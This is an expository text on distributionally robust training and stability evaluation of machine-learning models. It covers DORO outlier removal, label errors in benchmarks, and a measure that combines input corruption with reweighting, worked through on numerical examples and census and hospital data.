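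The proposed remedy, DORO, discards suspected outliers at every training step. It sorts each batch of cases by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest loss, and applies worst-case training to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε at 1%, and worst-case training set to use the worst 10%, it would drop the case with the highest loss and train on roughly the next ten. The user has to choose ε, which ideally should be no smaller than the true share of outliers.

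The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, training on the worst share of cases, and the same method with DORO.

| Data | Ordinary | Worst share | Worst share with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved worst-case training on all three datasets, but on COMPAS it beat ordinary training by only 0.3 points. On CivilComments, the uncertainty ranges for worst-case training with and without DORO overlap. The results also depended on group labels, which DORO doesn't use in training but Zhai and colleagues used to choose the settings and the best version of each model. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

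Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, object that DORO relies on outliers having higher losses than minority cases. If they don't, DORO discards the minority cases it should protect. On CelebA, DORO worked best with ε at 0.5%, while the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. If the highest losses all belonged to that group, DORO would drop more than half of it. The gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that this didn't happen at the best setting. Worst-group accuracy fell again at higher values of ε, as one would expect if DORO had begun to discard useful cases.

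Zeng and colleagues use the gradient of each case's loss instead, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that case better. For a logistic regression with input x, correct answer y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p that y is 1, the gradient is

(p − y) × (x, 1).

Suppose 20 minority cases have inputs near (0, 4) and one outlier has the input (3, 1). All have the label 1, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. Their losses are equal, so sorting by loss can't separate them. But the gradients of the minority cases all lie near (0, −3.6, −0.9), while the outlier's is (−2.7, −0.9, −0.9). Cases that the model gets right with confidence have gradients near zero. A program that clusters the gradients can treat dense clusters as groups and isolated points as outliers.

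To test this, Zeng and colleagues compared the groups their method found with the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. On Waterbirds with added outliers, such as blurred images and reversed labels, the method scored 0.75, and the better of two earlier methods scored 0.26. It scored 0.55 on COMPAS but only 0.26 on CivilComments, so it doesn't reliably recover the groups in every dataset. It also assumes that outliers are scattered. If annotators repeatedly mislabel one kind of case, as in *Domino*'s tests with noisy groups, the errors may form a cluster that looks like a minority. The method may also mistake a minority of only one or two cases for outliers.

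Two later methods treat contamination and population change as separate problems. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, assume that an adversary replaces a share ε of the training cases and that the population later shifts away from the clean data. They measure the shift by transport cost, partly because worst-case reweighting can amplify outliers. During training, they replace some averages over the data with estimates that a small share of extreme cases can't move far. They prove that the error from contamination grows at most in proportion to √ε, so four times as much contamination doubles the bound. The proof covers models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, with a restricted class of losses, so it doesn't apply to deep networks.

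The method in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) first reduces the weight of suspected outliers, then increases the weight of the hardest remaining cases. For ordinary losses, it includes a version of DORO as a special case. It also covers survival-time models, where one patient's loss depends on which other patients are still alive, so removing a record changes other patients' losses.

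They tested the new method on simulated patients, 90% from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers. Their measure, the C-index, is the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival. In the worse-off group, a standard model scored about 0.55, barely better than chance, and the new method scored about 0.70. On real breast cancer records with added outliers, a linear version of the method scored 0.61 in the worst group, against 0.57 for the best rival method. On a second set of records, it led the best rival by only 0.005, far less than the variation between runs, and its predictions were less accurate on average than those of every other linear model.

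Kim and colleagues made the outliers in the real records by assigning survival times that contradicted the prediction to the patients with the highest predicted risk. Such outliers tend to have high losses, so a method that looks for cases that raise the loss can find them more easily. The experiments therefore don't answer the objection that minority cases may have higher losses than the outliers.

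### Wrong labels in test data

The same confusion affects evaluation. Suppose three of the ten errors in the running example are correct answers with wrong labels. The true error rate is then 7%, and the stability under reweighting of single cases is 0.090 instead of 0.044. Worst-case reweighting doubles the weight of every apparent error, so the wrong labels rise from 3% of the reference data to 6% of the worst-case mix. With the labels corrected, the attacker in a corruption test needs 13 new errors instead of ten, which raises the transport cost from 0.05 to at least 0.17, unless the three relabelled cases are close to an error.

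If the loss depends on the model's confidence, wrong labels can gain far more weight than genuine errors. One such loss is the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. In the worst-case mix, each case has a weight proportional to e^(λ × loss), which is 1/p when λ = 1. A genuine error with p = 0.4 then gets a weight of 2.5. If the model is 99% sure of the right answer but the label is wrong, p is at most 0.01 and the weight is at least 100. A worst-case search therefore concentrates more on label mistakes as a good model becomes more confident.

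The effect on each group depends on which group has the wrong labels. If all three are in group B, its true error rate is 15% instead of 30%, and no mix of A and B can reach 20% error. If all three are in group A, overall error still reaches 20% when group B grows to about 65% of cases, close to the original 60%. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) studied this by reversing random test labels, leaving the model unchanged, and measuring calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On an income prediction task, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the smallest group's calibration error changed more than the largest group's.

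Standard test sets contain many wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C reuses these photographs with their original labels, so each wrong label is repeated in all 75 altered versions of the photograph.

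A test set built from model failures may have even more wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, and choosing photographs this way selects for label mistakes much as a worst-case search does. To estimate how many it contains, Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two large models gave the same answer. The shared answer was wrong 2.6% of the time on relabelled ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and it contradicted the label 14.8% of the time on ImageNet-A. If the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets, about 12% of these ImageNet-A labels are wrong. The true figure may be lower, since ImageNet-A is harder and the models may share more mistakes there.

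Language-model benchmarks also inherit errors from older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K in later benchmarks, some of them repeated across many generated variants. It also found questions with no single best answer, which relabelling cannot fix.

Discarding the highest losses, as DORO does in training, is unsafe in evaluation because it always makes the model look better. If a tester dropped five of the ten errors in the running example, the error rate would fall to 5.3% and the stability would rise to about 0.13, even if every label had been right. A separate test set can show whether discarding helped in training, but there is no such check when the discarded examples come from the test set itself. A tester can instead look only for groups whose members are similar to each other as well as hard for the model, as *Error Slice Discovery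 via Manifold Compactness* (2025) does. This reduces the influence of scattered wrong labels, but not of labelling mistakes concentrated in one kind of case.

The most direct remedy is to inspect the cases that gain the most weight, which in the running example means checking ten labels. But checking only the apparent errors makes the model look better than it is, because a model can also agree with a wrong label. On the 4,150 ImageNet photographs that show a valid object but had a wrong label, the classifier EVA-02 gave a correct answer about a third of the time. Yet its overall accuracy barely changed after the relabelling, from 91.33% to 91.38%, so it must have lost about as many points as it gained. This means it had matched the wrong label on at least about a third of these photographs. A tester who relabels the errors should also relabel a random sample of the cases the model apparently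 got right.

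## One measure in which examples can both move and change weight

The stability measure of Blanchet and colleagues puts corruption and reweighting on one scale. The tester may alter the reference cases and change how often they occur. Each kind of change carries a penalty, and the tester looks for the smallest total penalty at which the model's risk reaches the threshold r. In the running example, a mixture of both reaches 20% error with a smaller total penalty than either kind of change alone. The result depends heavily on how the two penalties are set, so a single value is not very informative about a model.

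### Giving each case a weight

Give each of the n reference cases a weight of 1. A case with weight 2 counts twice, and a case with weight 0 drops out. The tester can now change two things about case i: its input, and its weight, which goes from 1 to some wᵢ. The changes have to satisfy two conditions:

(w₁ + … + wₙ) / n = 1

(w₁ × loss₁ + … + wₙ × lossₙ) / n ≥ r

The first constraint keeps the total probability at 1. The second requires the weighted risk, calculated from the losses on the altered inputs, to reach the threshold. The stability measure is the lowest average cost per case among all sets of changes that satisfy both constraints.

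The underlying construction comes from *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023). Ordinary transport moves probability from one input to another. Blanchet and colleagues treat the weight as another coordinate, so reweighting a case is also a move, from (input, 1) to (input, w), and the mathematics of transport applies to both kinds of change. Their purpose was to train models and make decisions. They limit the total transport cost, find the highest risk that any change within the limit can produce, and choose the model for which that risk is lowest. The 2024 measure reverses the calculation for a finished model, fixing the risk and finding the lowest cost of a change that produces it.

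### What a change costs

The cost of changing one case is

θ₁ × w × d + θ₂ × φ(w), with φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1.

Here d is the squared straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, θ₁ is the penalty coefficient for corruption, and θ₂ is the penalty coefficient for reweighting. Changing a case's label carries an infinite penalty. The function φ is zero for an unchanged weight of 1 and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.39 for a weight of 2 and 0.15 for a weight of ½. When the weights average 1, the terms −w and +1 cancel in the average over all cases, leaving the KL divergence.

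The first term includes the factor w because a case with weight 2 represents twice as much probability, so moving it adds twice as much to the total as moving a case with weight 1. The total is therefore the same as for a two-step change in which the tester first reweights the reference data, adding θ₂ times the KL divergence, and then moves the reweighted data, adding θ₁ times the transport cost.

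Under this measure, both kinds of shift have a finite, usable size. With the coefficients for moving and reweighting both set to 0.4, increasing group B from 20% to 60% of cases is a shift of at most 0.4 × 0.382 = 0.153, however different the two groups are. Moving the ten nearest correct cases until they become errors is a shift of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A rise in the frequency of a disease also has a usable size, because it only requires giving more weight to the examples of sick patients.

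Raising θ₁ makes the search rely more on reweighting examples, and raising θ₂ makes it rely more on moving them. If θ₁ is infinite, no input can move, and the measure is θ₂ times the KL-based stability that Namkoong and colleagues defined, which also underlies the s-value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler. If θ₂ is infinite, every weight stays at 1, and the measure is θ₁ times the lowest transport cost of reaching the threshold.

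### Replacing the search with one unknown number

A direct search would have to consider every combination of n new inputs and n new weights. A step called duality reduces this to a search over a single number, h. Suppose that someone pays the tester h for each unit of weighted risk, and the tester still has to pay for the changes. Both the payment and the cost of moving a case are proportional to its weight, so the best new input doesn't depend on the weight. For a case with original input x̂, the best net gain per unit of weight is

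G(x̂) = the maximum over x of [h × loss(x) − θ₁ × d(x, x̂)].

The tester then chooses the weights. A case with a large gain deserves more weight, but φ makes large weights expensive, and the best compromise is a weight proportional to e^(G/θ₂). Scaling the weights so that they average 1 and putting them back into the total gives

stability = the maximum over h ≥ 0 of [h × r − θ₂ × ln E(e^(G/θ₂))],

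where E is the average over the reference cases. The first term is what the tester earns for reaching a risk of exactly r. The second is the highest net profit available at that rate of pay. Any change that reaches r earns at least the first term and can't make more profit than the second, so it must cost at least the difference. Every value of h therefore gives a lower bound on the cost, and the formula takes the highest one. With θ₁ infinite, G is just h times the loss, and the formula becomes the one for KL-based stability, multiplied by θ₂.

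The best h is also the rate at which the cost grows as the threshold rises. If h is 0.2, raising the error threshold by one percentage point raises the cost by about 0.002.

### When the formula is exact

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the highest lower bound equals the true lowest cost under four conditions. The possible inputs and weights must form a compact set, which excludes inputs or weights of unlimited size. The cost must be continuous. The loss must be upper semicontinuous. For a classifier, this means that an input exactly on the boundary between right and wrong counts as an error, so a nearest error exists. Finally, r must be below the highest loss that any input can produce.

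The KL formula allows weights of any size, so this theorem doesn't strictly cover it. A second theorem in the appendix, for a finite set of reference cases, drops the compactness condition. As printed, however, it requires r to be below the model's current risk, so the unchanged data already reach the threshold and the measure is zero. The measure is useful when r is above the current risk. *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, has the same requirement that r be below the current risk.

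This looks like a mistake in the statement, and the formula is probably sound. The proof needs one change that takes the risk strictly above r, and it uses the unchanged data as its example, which works only if their risk is already above r. When the current risk is lower, another allowed change that takes it past r should work. The 2023 paper also notes that duality holds for finite reference data. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (Chen and Roth, 2026) describes that earlier result as covering a finite sample and a single condition on the average weight, which is the setting here. It also proves duality without compactness for the wider framework, under conditions that include a limit on how much rare, very large losses can contribute. Both results concern the original question, the highest risk within a fixed budget.

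A tester can check the answer for a particular model without any of these theorems. If a set of changes reaches r at a cost equal to the lower bound, no other set can reach r at a lower cost.

### The calculation for 100 cases

With 0/1 loss, the gain G has a simple form. Let D be a case's squared distance to error. Moving the input part of the way to an error earns nothing, so a case either stays where it is or moves exactly as far as the nearest error, and

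G = h − θ₁D if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Cases already wrong have D = 0 and a gain of h. Correct cases with D above h/θ₁ do not move. The calculation therefore needs only the distances to error. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the remaining problem is convex in h, so a simple search finds the best h.

The running example has ten errors, ten correct cases with D = 0.5, and 80 correct cases with D of 4 or more. Let the coefficients on moving and reweighting both be 0.4, and let the target error rate r be 20%. Moving a correct case yields a gain only if h exceeds 0.4 × D, which is 0.2 for the ten near cases and at least 1.6 for the 80 distant ones. The lower bound is 0.0088 at h = 0.1, 0.0149 at h = 0.2 and 0.0076 at h = 0.3, and it is largest at exactly h = 0.2.

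At h = 0.2, the errors have weights proportional to e^(0.2/0.4), or 1.65, and all other cases to 1. Dividing by the average, 1.065, gives each error a weight of 1.55 and every other case a weight of 0.94. The original errors now make up 15.5% of the data. The other 4.5 points must come from the ten near cases, which together hold 9.4% of the probability, so about 48% of their mass moves across the boundary.

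| Allowed changes, with each permitted change priced at 0.4 | Lowest cost of 20% error |
|---|---|
| Corruption only | 0.0200 |
| Reweighting only | 0.0178 |
| Both | 0.0149 |

Of the 0.0149, about 0.0090 comes from moving inputs and 0.0058 from reweighting. This plan reaches 20% error with a total equal to the lower bound, so no plan can reach that error with a smaller total.

Combining reweighting with moving inputs gives a smaller total because φ is flat around a weight of 1, so the first small changes in weight add almost nothing to it and each further one adds more. Moving a near case always adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per unit of added error. The plan with the smallest total reweights until the next bit of error would add more than 0.2 that way, and then moves inputs.

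The measure also depends on the threshold. With the same penalties for moving and reweighting, it is 0.0049 for a threshold of 15%, where only the weights change. It is 0.0376 for a threshold of 30%, where all ten near cases move and also gain weight. Between about 15.5% and 24.9%, raising the threshold changes only the share of near cases that move, and each percentage point adds exactly 0.002 to the measure.

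### The most sensitive distribution

The solution also describes the altered data set that reaches the threshold with the smallest change under this measure. Blanchet and colleagues call this data set the most sensitive distribution. Each case in it moves to the input that maximises h × loss − θ₁ × d, at the best value of h, and has a weight proportional to e^(G/θ₂). A tester can see from this data set which cases gained weight and which inputs changed.

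They illustrate it with 200 points on a plane, in two classes, and a logistic regression that separates them. The task is to change the data until the average loss, which depends on the model's confidence, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the points can only be reweighted, a few near the boundary take on very large weights, and if they can only be moved, many move a long way. When the penalties for moving and reweighting are both 0.4, more points change, but each changes moderately. They consider this last data set the more reasonable test. It is less extreme, but an example with 200 artificial points can't establish that real shifts look like it.

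To separate the two contributions, they compute the risk on the moved inputs with all weights reset to 1, then attribute the increase at this step to corruption and the rest to reweighting. In the running example, moving the inputs raises the error from 10% to 14.8%, and applying the weights raises it to 20%, so corruption contributes about 4.8 points and reweighting about 5.2. Applying the weights first would give 4.5 points to corruption and 5.5 to reweighting. The split is therefore partly a convention, although the order makes little difference here.

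The example also has a tie that software has to handle. At h = 0.2, the net gain from moving a near case is zero, so the formula doesn't determine whether the case moves. If all ten near cases stay, the error is 15.5%, and if all ten move, it is 24.9%. A program that gives each case a single new position can't reach exactly 20%, but moving five of the ten comes close, at 20.2%. The tie doesn't affect the value of the measure.

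### Computing the measure for real models

For some losses, the best new input has an exact formula. If the loss is linear in the input, a·x + b, every input moves in the direction of a by h‖a‖/(2θ₁), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This move adds h²‖a‖²/(4θ₁) to the gain. The same approach works for losses made of several linear pieces, such as that of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that penalises points on the wrong side of a boundary or too close to it. The whole calculation is then a convex program that standard software can solve.

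Neural networks have no such formula. Blanchet and colleagues use gradients instead:

1. Start with the original inputs and h = 1.
2. Take several gradient steps that change each input so as to increase h × loss − θ₁ × d.
3. Take one gradient step that changes h so as to increase the lower bound.
4. Repeat from step 2, then report the lower bound and the most sensitive distribution.

The second step closely resembles adversarial training, and any attack algorithm could carry it out. In adversarial training, the outer steps adjust the model's parameters, whereas here the model stays fixed and the outer steps adjust h. The procedure converges to the right answer if the search in the second step is nearly optimal.

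An imperfect search makes the model look too stable. If the search misses the best altered input, G is too small, so the formula subtracts too little and the result is too high for every h. With the weak attack from the earlier example, which finds only alterations of size 0.9 for the ten near cases, the measure would rise from 0.0149 to 0.0178, the value for reweighting alone. The tester would overestimate stability by about 20% and wrongly conclude that corruption plays almost no part.

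Stopping the search for h too early has the opposite effect, because a poor value of h gives a lower bound further below the true cost. If the reported value no longer changes as h changes, the tester has therefore dealt with only one of the two errors. Running a stronger attack on the inputs is a separate check.

### Why prices are hard to compare

Blanchet and colleagues vary the two prices together according to the rule

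1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 5.

Equal prices are then 0.4 each. If one price is infinite, the other is 0.2, so the rule halves the price of corruption when it is the only option, and does the same for reweighting. In the running example, the measure is 0.0100 for corruption only, 0.0149 for equal prices and 0.0089 for reweighting only. The value for equal prices is the highest only because each price is twice what it is when the other is infinite. It doesn't show that the model is most stable when both kinds of change are possible, since allowing a second kind of change can't make the threshold harder to reach.

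The number 5 is arbitrary. The 2023 paper uses 1 on the right-hand side, as does Li (2024), in *Stability Analysis via Distribution Perturbation*, a talk on the measure by one of its inventors. Equal prices are then 2 each, and the running example has a stability of 0.074 instead of 0.0149. An advantage of using 1 is that the extremes are the plain transport cost, 0.050, and the plain KL divergence, 0.044. Multiplying both prices by the same number multiplies every result by that number, so rankings don't change, but results from studies with different constants must be rescaled before they can be compared.

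Comparing two models is fair if the penalties for moving examples and changing their weight are the same for both, but which model scores better can depend on those penalties. For example, a rival model might make eight errors in 100 cases, with twelve correct cases at a squared distance to error of 0.25 and the rest far from any error. This model is more accurate than the one in the running example, but an attacker doesn't have to move examples as far to cause errors.

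| θ₁ | θ₂ | Running example | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | infinite | 0.0100 | 0.0060 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0118 | 0.0074 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0110 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0147 | 0.0131 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0111 | 0.0178 |
| infinite | 0.2 | 0.0089 | 0.0143 |

A tester who chose equal prices would prefer the first model, and one who chose 1 and 0.25 would prefer the rival. The full set of values shows that the first model is better when corruption is the main concern, and the rival is better when reweighting is. It also shows roughly where the ranking changes, so a tester who can't settle on exact prices may still be able to decide which side of that point applies. Blanchet and colleagues likewise compare models over a range of prices. Values in the same row can be compared directly, but differences down a column reflect changes in both the kind of shift and the general level of prices.

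A tester can compare settings as well as models by holding one penalty fixed. When θ₁ and θ₂ are both 0.4, the first model's stability is 0.0149. Raising only θ₁ to infinity increases it to 0.0178, and raising only θ₂ to infinity increases it to 0.0200. Each increase comes only from penalizing one kind of change more heavily.

The meaning of θ₂ also depends on the function φ. Blanchet and colleagues offer (w − 1)² as an alternative, which corresponds to the χ²-divergence and requires a search over two unknown numbers instead of one. In the running example, with θ₁ and θ₂ both still at 0.4, this choice would raise the measure's value for reweighting alone from 0.018 to 0.044. The smallest value for any mixture would be about 0.018, and that mixture would move 79% of the near cases' mass instead of 48%. Setting θ₁ equal to θ₂ therefore doesn't give the two kinds of change equal importance.

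### Choosing a distance

Doubling every distance has the same effect as making θ₁ four times as large. In the running example, with penalties of 0.4, the smallest change would then be to reweight the cases without moving even the near ones. A tester can correct for this by lowering θ₁, but that doesn't help when features have different units. If the features are income in dollars and age in years, a change of one dollar counts as much as a change of one year until the tester rescales them.

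Categorical features cause a further difficulty. A common method gives each occupation its own feature, which is 1 for people in that occupation and 0 for everyone else. Any change of occupation then has a squared distance of 2, whether from cook to chef or from cook to surgeon. The definition also assumes that the set of possible inputs is convex, so it includes every point between any two inputs. A gradient-based search can therefore produce an input that is 0.7 cook and 0.3 surgeon, and count the resulting error even though no such person exists.

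Blanchet and colleagues also use the measure to study single features. They compute it again with changes to all other features ruled out, and a low value means that the model is sensitive to the remaining feature. For example, suppose that a linear classifier uses the score 3x₁ + x₂ and that a case with a score of 1 becomes an error at 0. The squared distance to error is 0.11 if only x₁ can change and 1 if only x₂ can. However, the measure still allows reweighting, so no feature can have a stability above the value for reweighting alone. Features that barely affect the model all have values close to that limit, so the ranking among them means little.

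### Fixed labels and missing groups

As in any corruption test, the moves must be small enough that the original answers remain correct. The search does not enforce this limit, and it is most likely to move examples too far when the measure penalizes corruption only lightly and the threshold is high.

Wrong labels in the reference data distort this measure too. If three of the ten errors are correct answers with wrong labels, as supposed earlier, and those three cases aren't close to a real error, the true stability at penalties of 0.4 is 0.0222, not 0.0149. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish shifts that happen after someone chooses a model from contamination already in the data. A cautious analyst prepares for later shifts by looking for the worst data that might come, but handles contamination by trying to recover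 the better data that came before it. The stability measure covers only later shifts, so any cleaning has to happen before the calculation.

The measure also doesn't use groups, since each case has its own weight. With 0/1 loss, its value is 0.0149 for both the running example and the earlier variant with the same distances and a 10% error rate in both groups.

A tester could require all cases in a group to share one weight. With penalties of 0.4, the stability would then be 0.0195 for the running example and 0.0200 for the model with equal error rates. The difference is small because growth in group B adds few errors relative to its penalty. In the change with the lowest total penalty, group B grows only from 20% to 22%, and corruption causes almost all of the remaining increase in errors. The two stabilities differ clearly only when θ₁ is much higher. If θ₁ is infinite, for instance, the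 running example has a finite stability and the model with equal error rates has an infinite one.

### Cheap changes and likely changes

With this measure, the tester doesn't have to specify in advance whether inputs or proportions will change, or which cases will be involved, because the search determines this. But the penalties, the distance, φ and the fixed labels determine what counts as a small change, and therefore which mixture of changes the search finds.

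If the calculation is accurate, a stability of 0.0149 guarantees that every change with a lower cost leaves the error below 20%. It doesn't measure how likely the lowest-cost harmful change is, and a change with a higher cost needn't be harmful. For example, reweighting the data to leave only group A would have a cost of 0.4 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.089, which is six times the stability, yet the error rate would fall to 5%. A tester who expects a particular shift should calculate the risk under that shift directly.

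## What the combined measure found on tabular data and language models

Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to artificial points, census records and hospital records, and later adapted it to language models. On the census and hospital records, a network trained against altered inputs was the most stable when the penalty for corruption was low, and a network trained to avoid large losses was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. This suggests that the measure works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the measure predicts how a model will do on new data, because the two training methods minimise almost the same quantities that the measure uses, and none of the experiments includes a natural shift.

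### What the altered points look like

The 200 artificial points from the previous section form two round clouds of 100, centred at (2, 2) and (−1, −1). The changes described there were the smallest that raised the logarithmic loss to its threshold. Blanchet and colleagues repeated the exercise with 0/1 loss, starting from an error rate of 1%, or two points, and aiming for 30%. If only the weights can change, those two points have to make up 30% of the total weight, so each must count 30 times as much as before. If only the inputs can change, 58 more points have to cross the boundary. They stop just past it because moving them further would make the change larger without adding any error. Under the logarithmic loss, a point adds more to the risk the further it goes past the boundary, so the search moves points much further.

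Blanchet and colleagues also tracked the risk on the altered data during the search and found that it settled at the threshold. The slope of the lower bound with respect to h, the single unknown number in the formula, equals the threshold minus this risk, so the two match when h has reached its best value. The search over inputs still needs a separate check.

### Three ways to train a network on income data

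The main experiment uses records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to predict whether a working Californian earns more than $50,000 a year. The records have 76 features, most of them yes-or-no columns for categories such as occupation. Blanchet and colleagues trained small networks with 16 hidden units on 2,000 people and measured the networks' stability on another 2,000.

They compared three training methods. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training, in the version used here, minimises

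A(γ) = the average over cases of the maximum over x of [loss(x) − γ × d(x, x̂)],

where x̂ is the original input and d is the squared distance from it. Each training case may move to an input where the network does worse, at a price of γ per unit of squared distance. The network therefore learns to do well on the nearby inputs that would harm it most.

Tilted training leaves the inputs alone and minimises

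T(t) = t × ln E(e^(loss/t)),

where E is the average over the training cases. The exponential gives extra influence to cases with high losses, and a smaller t gives them more. Suppose that ten of 100 cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.10, but the tilted loss is 0.16 when t is 1 and 0.77 when t is 0.1. For both methods, Blanchet and colleagues tried ten settings from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

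The risk threshold was a logarithmic loss of 3.0, far above the 0.69 of a network that gives both answers a probability of 50%. To have a loss of 3.0 in every case, a network would have to give the right answer a probability of about 5%. The experiment therefore measures how much the data must change before the network is confidently wrong, well past the point where its predictions become useless.

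Adversarial training and tilted training were both markedly more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training did best when the measure's settings favoured corruption, and tilted training did best when they favoured reweighting. Each method was still more stable than ordinary training against the kind of shift it handled less well. In a talk on the work, Li made a stronger claim than these results support, saying that adversarial training "is not stable under sub-population shifts" and that tilted training is not stable under corruptions.

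The pattern was similar on two other datasets. The first came from the same survey, and the task was to predict whether Californians under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The second covered 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil between February and May 2020, and the task was to predict who would die. Adversarial training again did best when the penalty on corruption was low, and tilted training when the penalty on reweighting was low.

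The results for reweighting are the least certain. Blanchet and colleagues found that the measure varied more between runs when the corruption penalty was very high, especially for tilted training, and that most of this variation came from the choice of evaluation cases. Such variation is likely with a threshold as high as 3.0, because of the difficulty with rare, large losses that Namkoong and colleagues analysed.

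### Why the two methods were likely to win

The success of each method against its own kind of shift follows almost directly from the formula for the measure. If weights can't change, the formula reduces to

stability = the maximum over h of h × [r − A(θ₁/h)],

where A is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. If inputs can't change, it becomes

stability = the maximum over h of h × [r − T(θ₂/h)],

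where T is the tilted loss. A network with a lower A or T at the relevant setting is therefore more stable by definition.

The comparison mainly shows that training for a quantity improves that quantity. The improvement was not completely guaranteed, because it had to carry over from the people in the training data to new people from the same source. The settings that gave the best validation accuracy may also differ from those that matter most in the formula.

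Each method also beat ordinary training against the other kind of shift, which is more informative, but this may partly be an effect of confidence. Halving every coefficient of a logistic regression lowers its confidence in every answer without changing any of the answers. If the original model gives the right answer 95% probability in some case, raising the loss to 3.0 means altering the input until the model gives the wrong answer about 95% probability. After the coefficients are halved, this takes about 2.2 times the squared distance, even though the model makes the same errors as before.

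Reweighting has a similar weakness, because a less confident model has smaller losses on the cases it gets badly wrong. A training method could raise both kinds of stability at this threshold just by making the network less confident. The same comparison with 0/1 loss would have distinguished lower confidence from better answers, but on the census and hospital records Blanchet and colleagues used 0/1 loss only to study single features.

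### Splitting the extra risk into two parts

Blanchet and colleagues applied the split from the previous section to the income network with ordinary training, at five settings of the penalties on corruption and reweighting. They counted the rise in risk from moving the inputs as corruption, and the further rise from changing the sample weights as reweighting. Each part grew as its penalty became lower.

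The table shows how the split changes with the prices in the running example, where the error rises from 10% to 20%.

| Corruption price θ₁ | Reweighting price θ₂ | Points from corruption | Points from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | infinite | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 10.0 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. Raising the corruption penalty from 0.25 to 0.5, and changing the reweighting penalty to match, changes the increase from 89% corruption to 89% reweighting. A tester who reports that a model is "mainly sensitive to corruption" therefore has to state the penalties too.

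The order of the two steps makes little difference in the running example when corruption and reweighting are penalized equally, but it can matter much more in other cases. Suppose a model makes no errors on 100 cases, and the altered data turn one case into an error and give it a weight of 20. If the input is corrupted first, the error rises to 1%, and the new weight then raises it to 20%, so corruption accounts for 1 point and reweighting for 19. If the weight changes first, the error stays at zero because the case is still correct, and corruption then accounts for all 20 points.

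### Which features a model depends on

To study single features, Blanchet and colleagues allowed only one feature to change at a time. They used 0/1 loss, an error threshold of 40%, and penalties of 1 for corruption and 0.25 for reweighting.

On the income data, the network was most sensitive to the column for the race category "American Indian", followed by the columns for adopted sons, chefs and cooks, grandchildren, and people living in institutions. For a logistic regression trained on the same data, the American Indian column came second, after farm workers. Blanchet and colleagues took this as a warning of possible discrimination and checked accuracy by race. The network was right 82% of the time overall but only 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy.

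This connection is suggestive but incomplete, since the paper doesn't report which group had the 72% accuracy. The group may also be small. If it made up 1% of the 5,000 people set aside to test the training methods, its accuracy would have a standard error of about six points, and the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low.

They then tried two forms of adversarial training, one that let all the race columns change and one that let only the American Indian column change. The second, which they call targeted adversarial training, gave the best accuracy for the worst-served racial group, ahead of the ordinary network, the logistic regression and the network trained on all the race columns. A plausible reason is that a network can't safely rely on a column that may change during training. The same method gave the largest improvement on the insurance data, where the American Indian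 column ranked third for both models. But they didn't compare it with targeted training on a column that the measure had ranked as harmless, so it's hard to know how much the ranking contributed.

This method can also create impossible records, like the mixed occupations in the previous section. If only the American Indian column can change, a person recorded as white can gain all or part of a second race while still being recorded as fully white. The method therefore tests how strongly the model's output depends on the column, which isn't the same as how well the model works for people in that category.

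For a logistic regression, a tester could rank the features by sensitivity without the measure. If a case has score s and a feature has coefficient a, the squared distance to error through that feature alone is (s/a)². A larger coefficient shortens this distance by the same factor for every case. As long as features can take any value, the most sensitive feature is the one with the largest coefficient in absolute value. The measure is more useful for a neural network, where no single coefficient describes a feature's effect.

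Blanchet and colleagues also compared how sensitive the two kinds of model were overall. The logistic regression was less sensitive than the network on the income data, a result they relate to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The order was reversed on the insurance data.

| Data | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, network | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
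| Income | 83% | 82% | Logistic regression |
| Insurance | 67% | 71% | Network |
| COVID-19 | 70% | 69% | Logistic regression |

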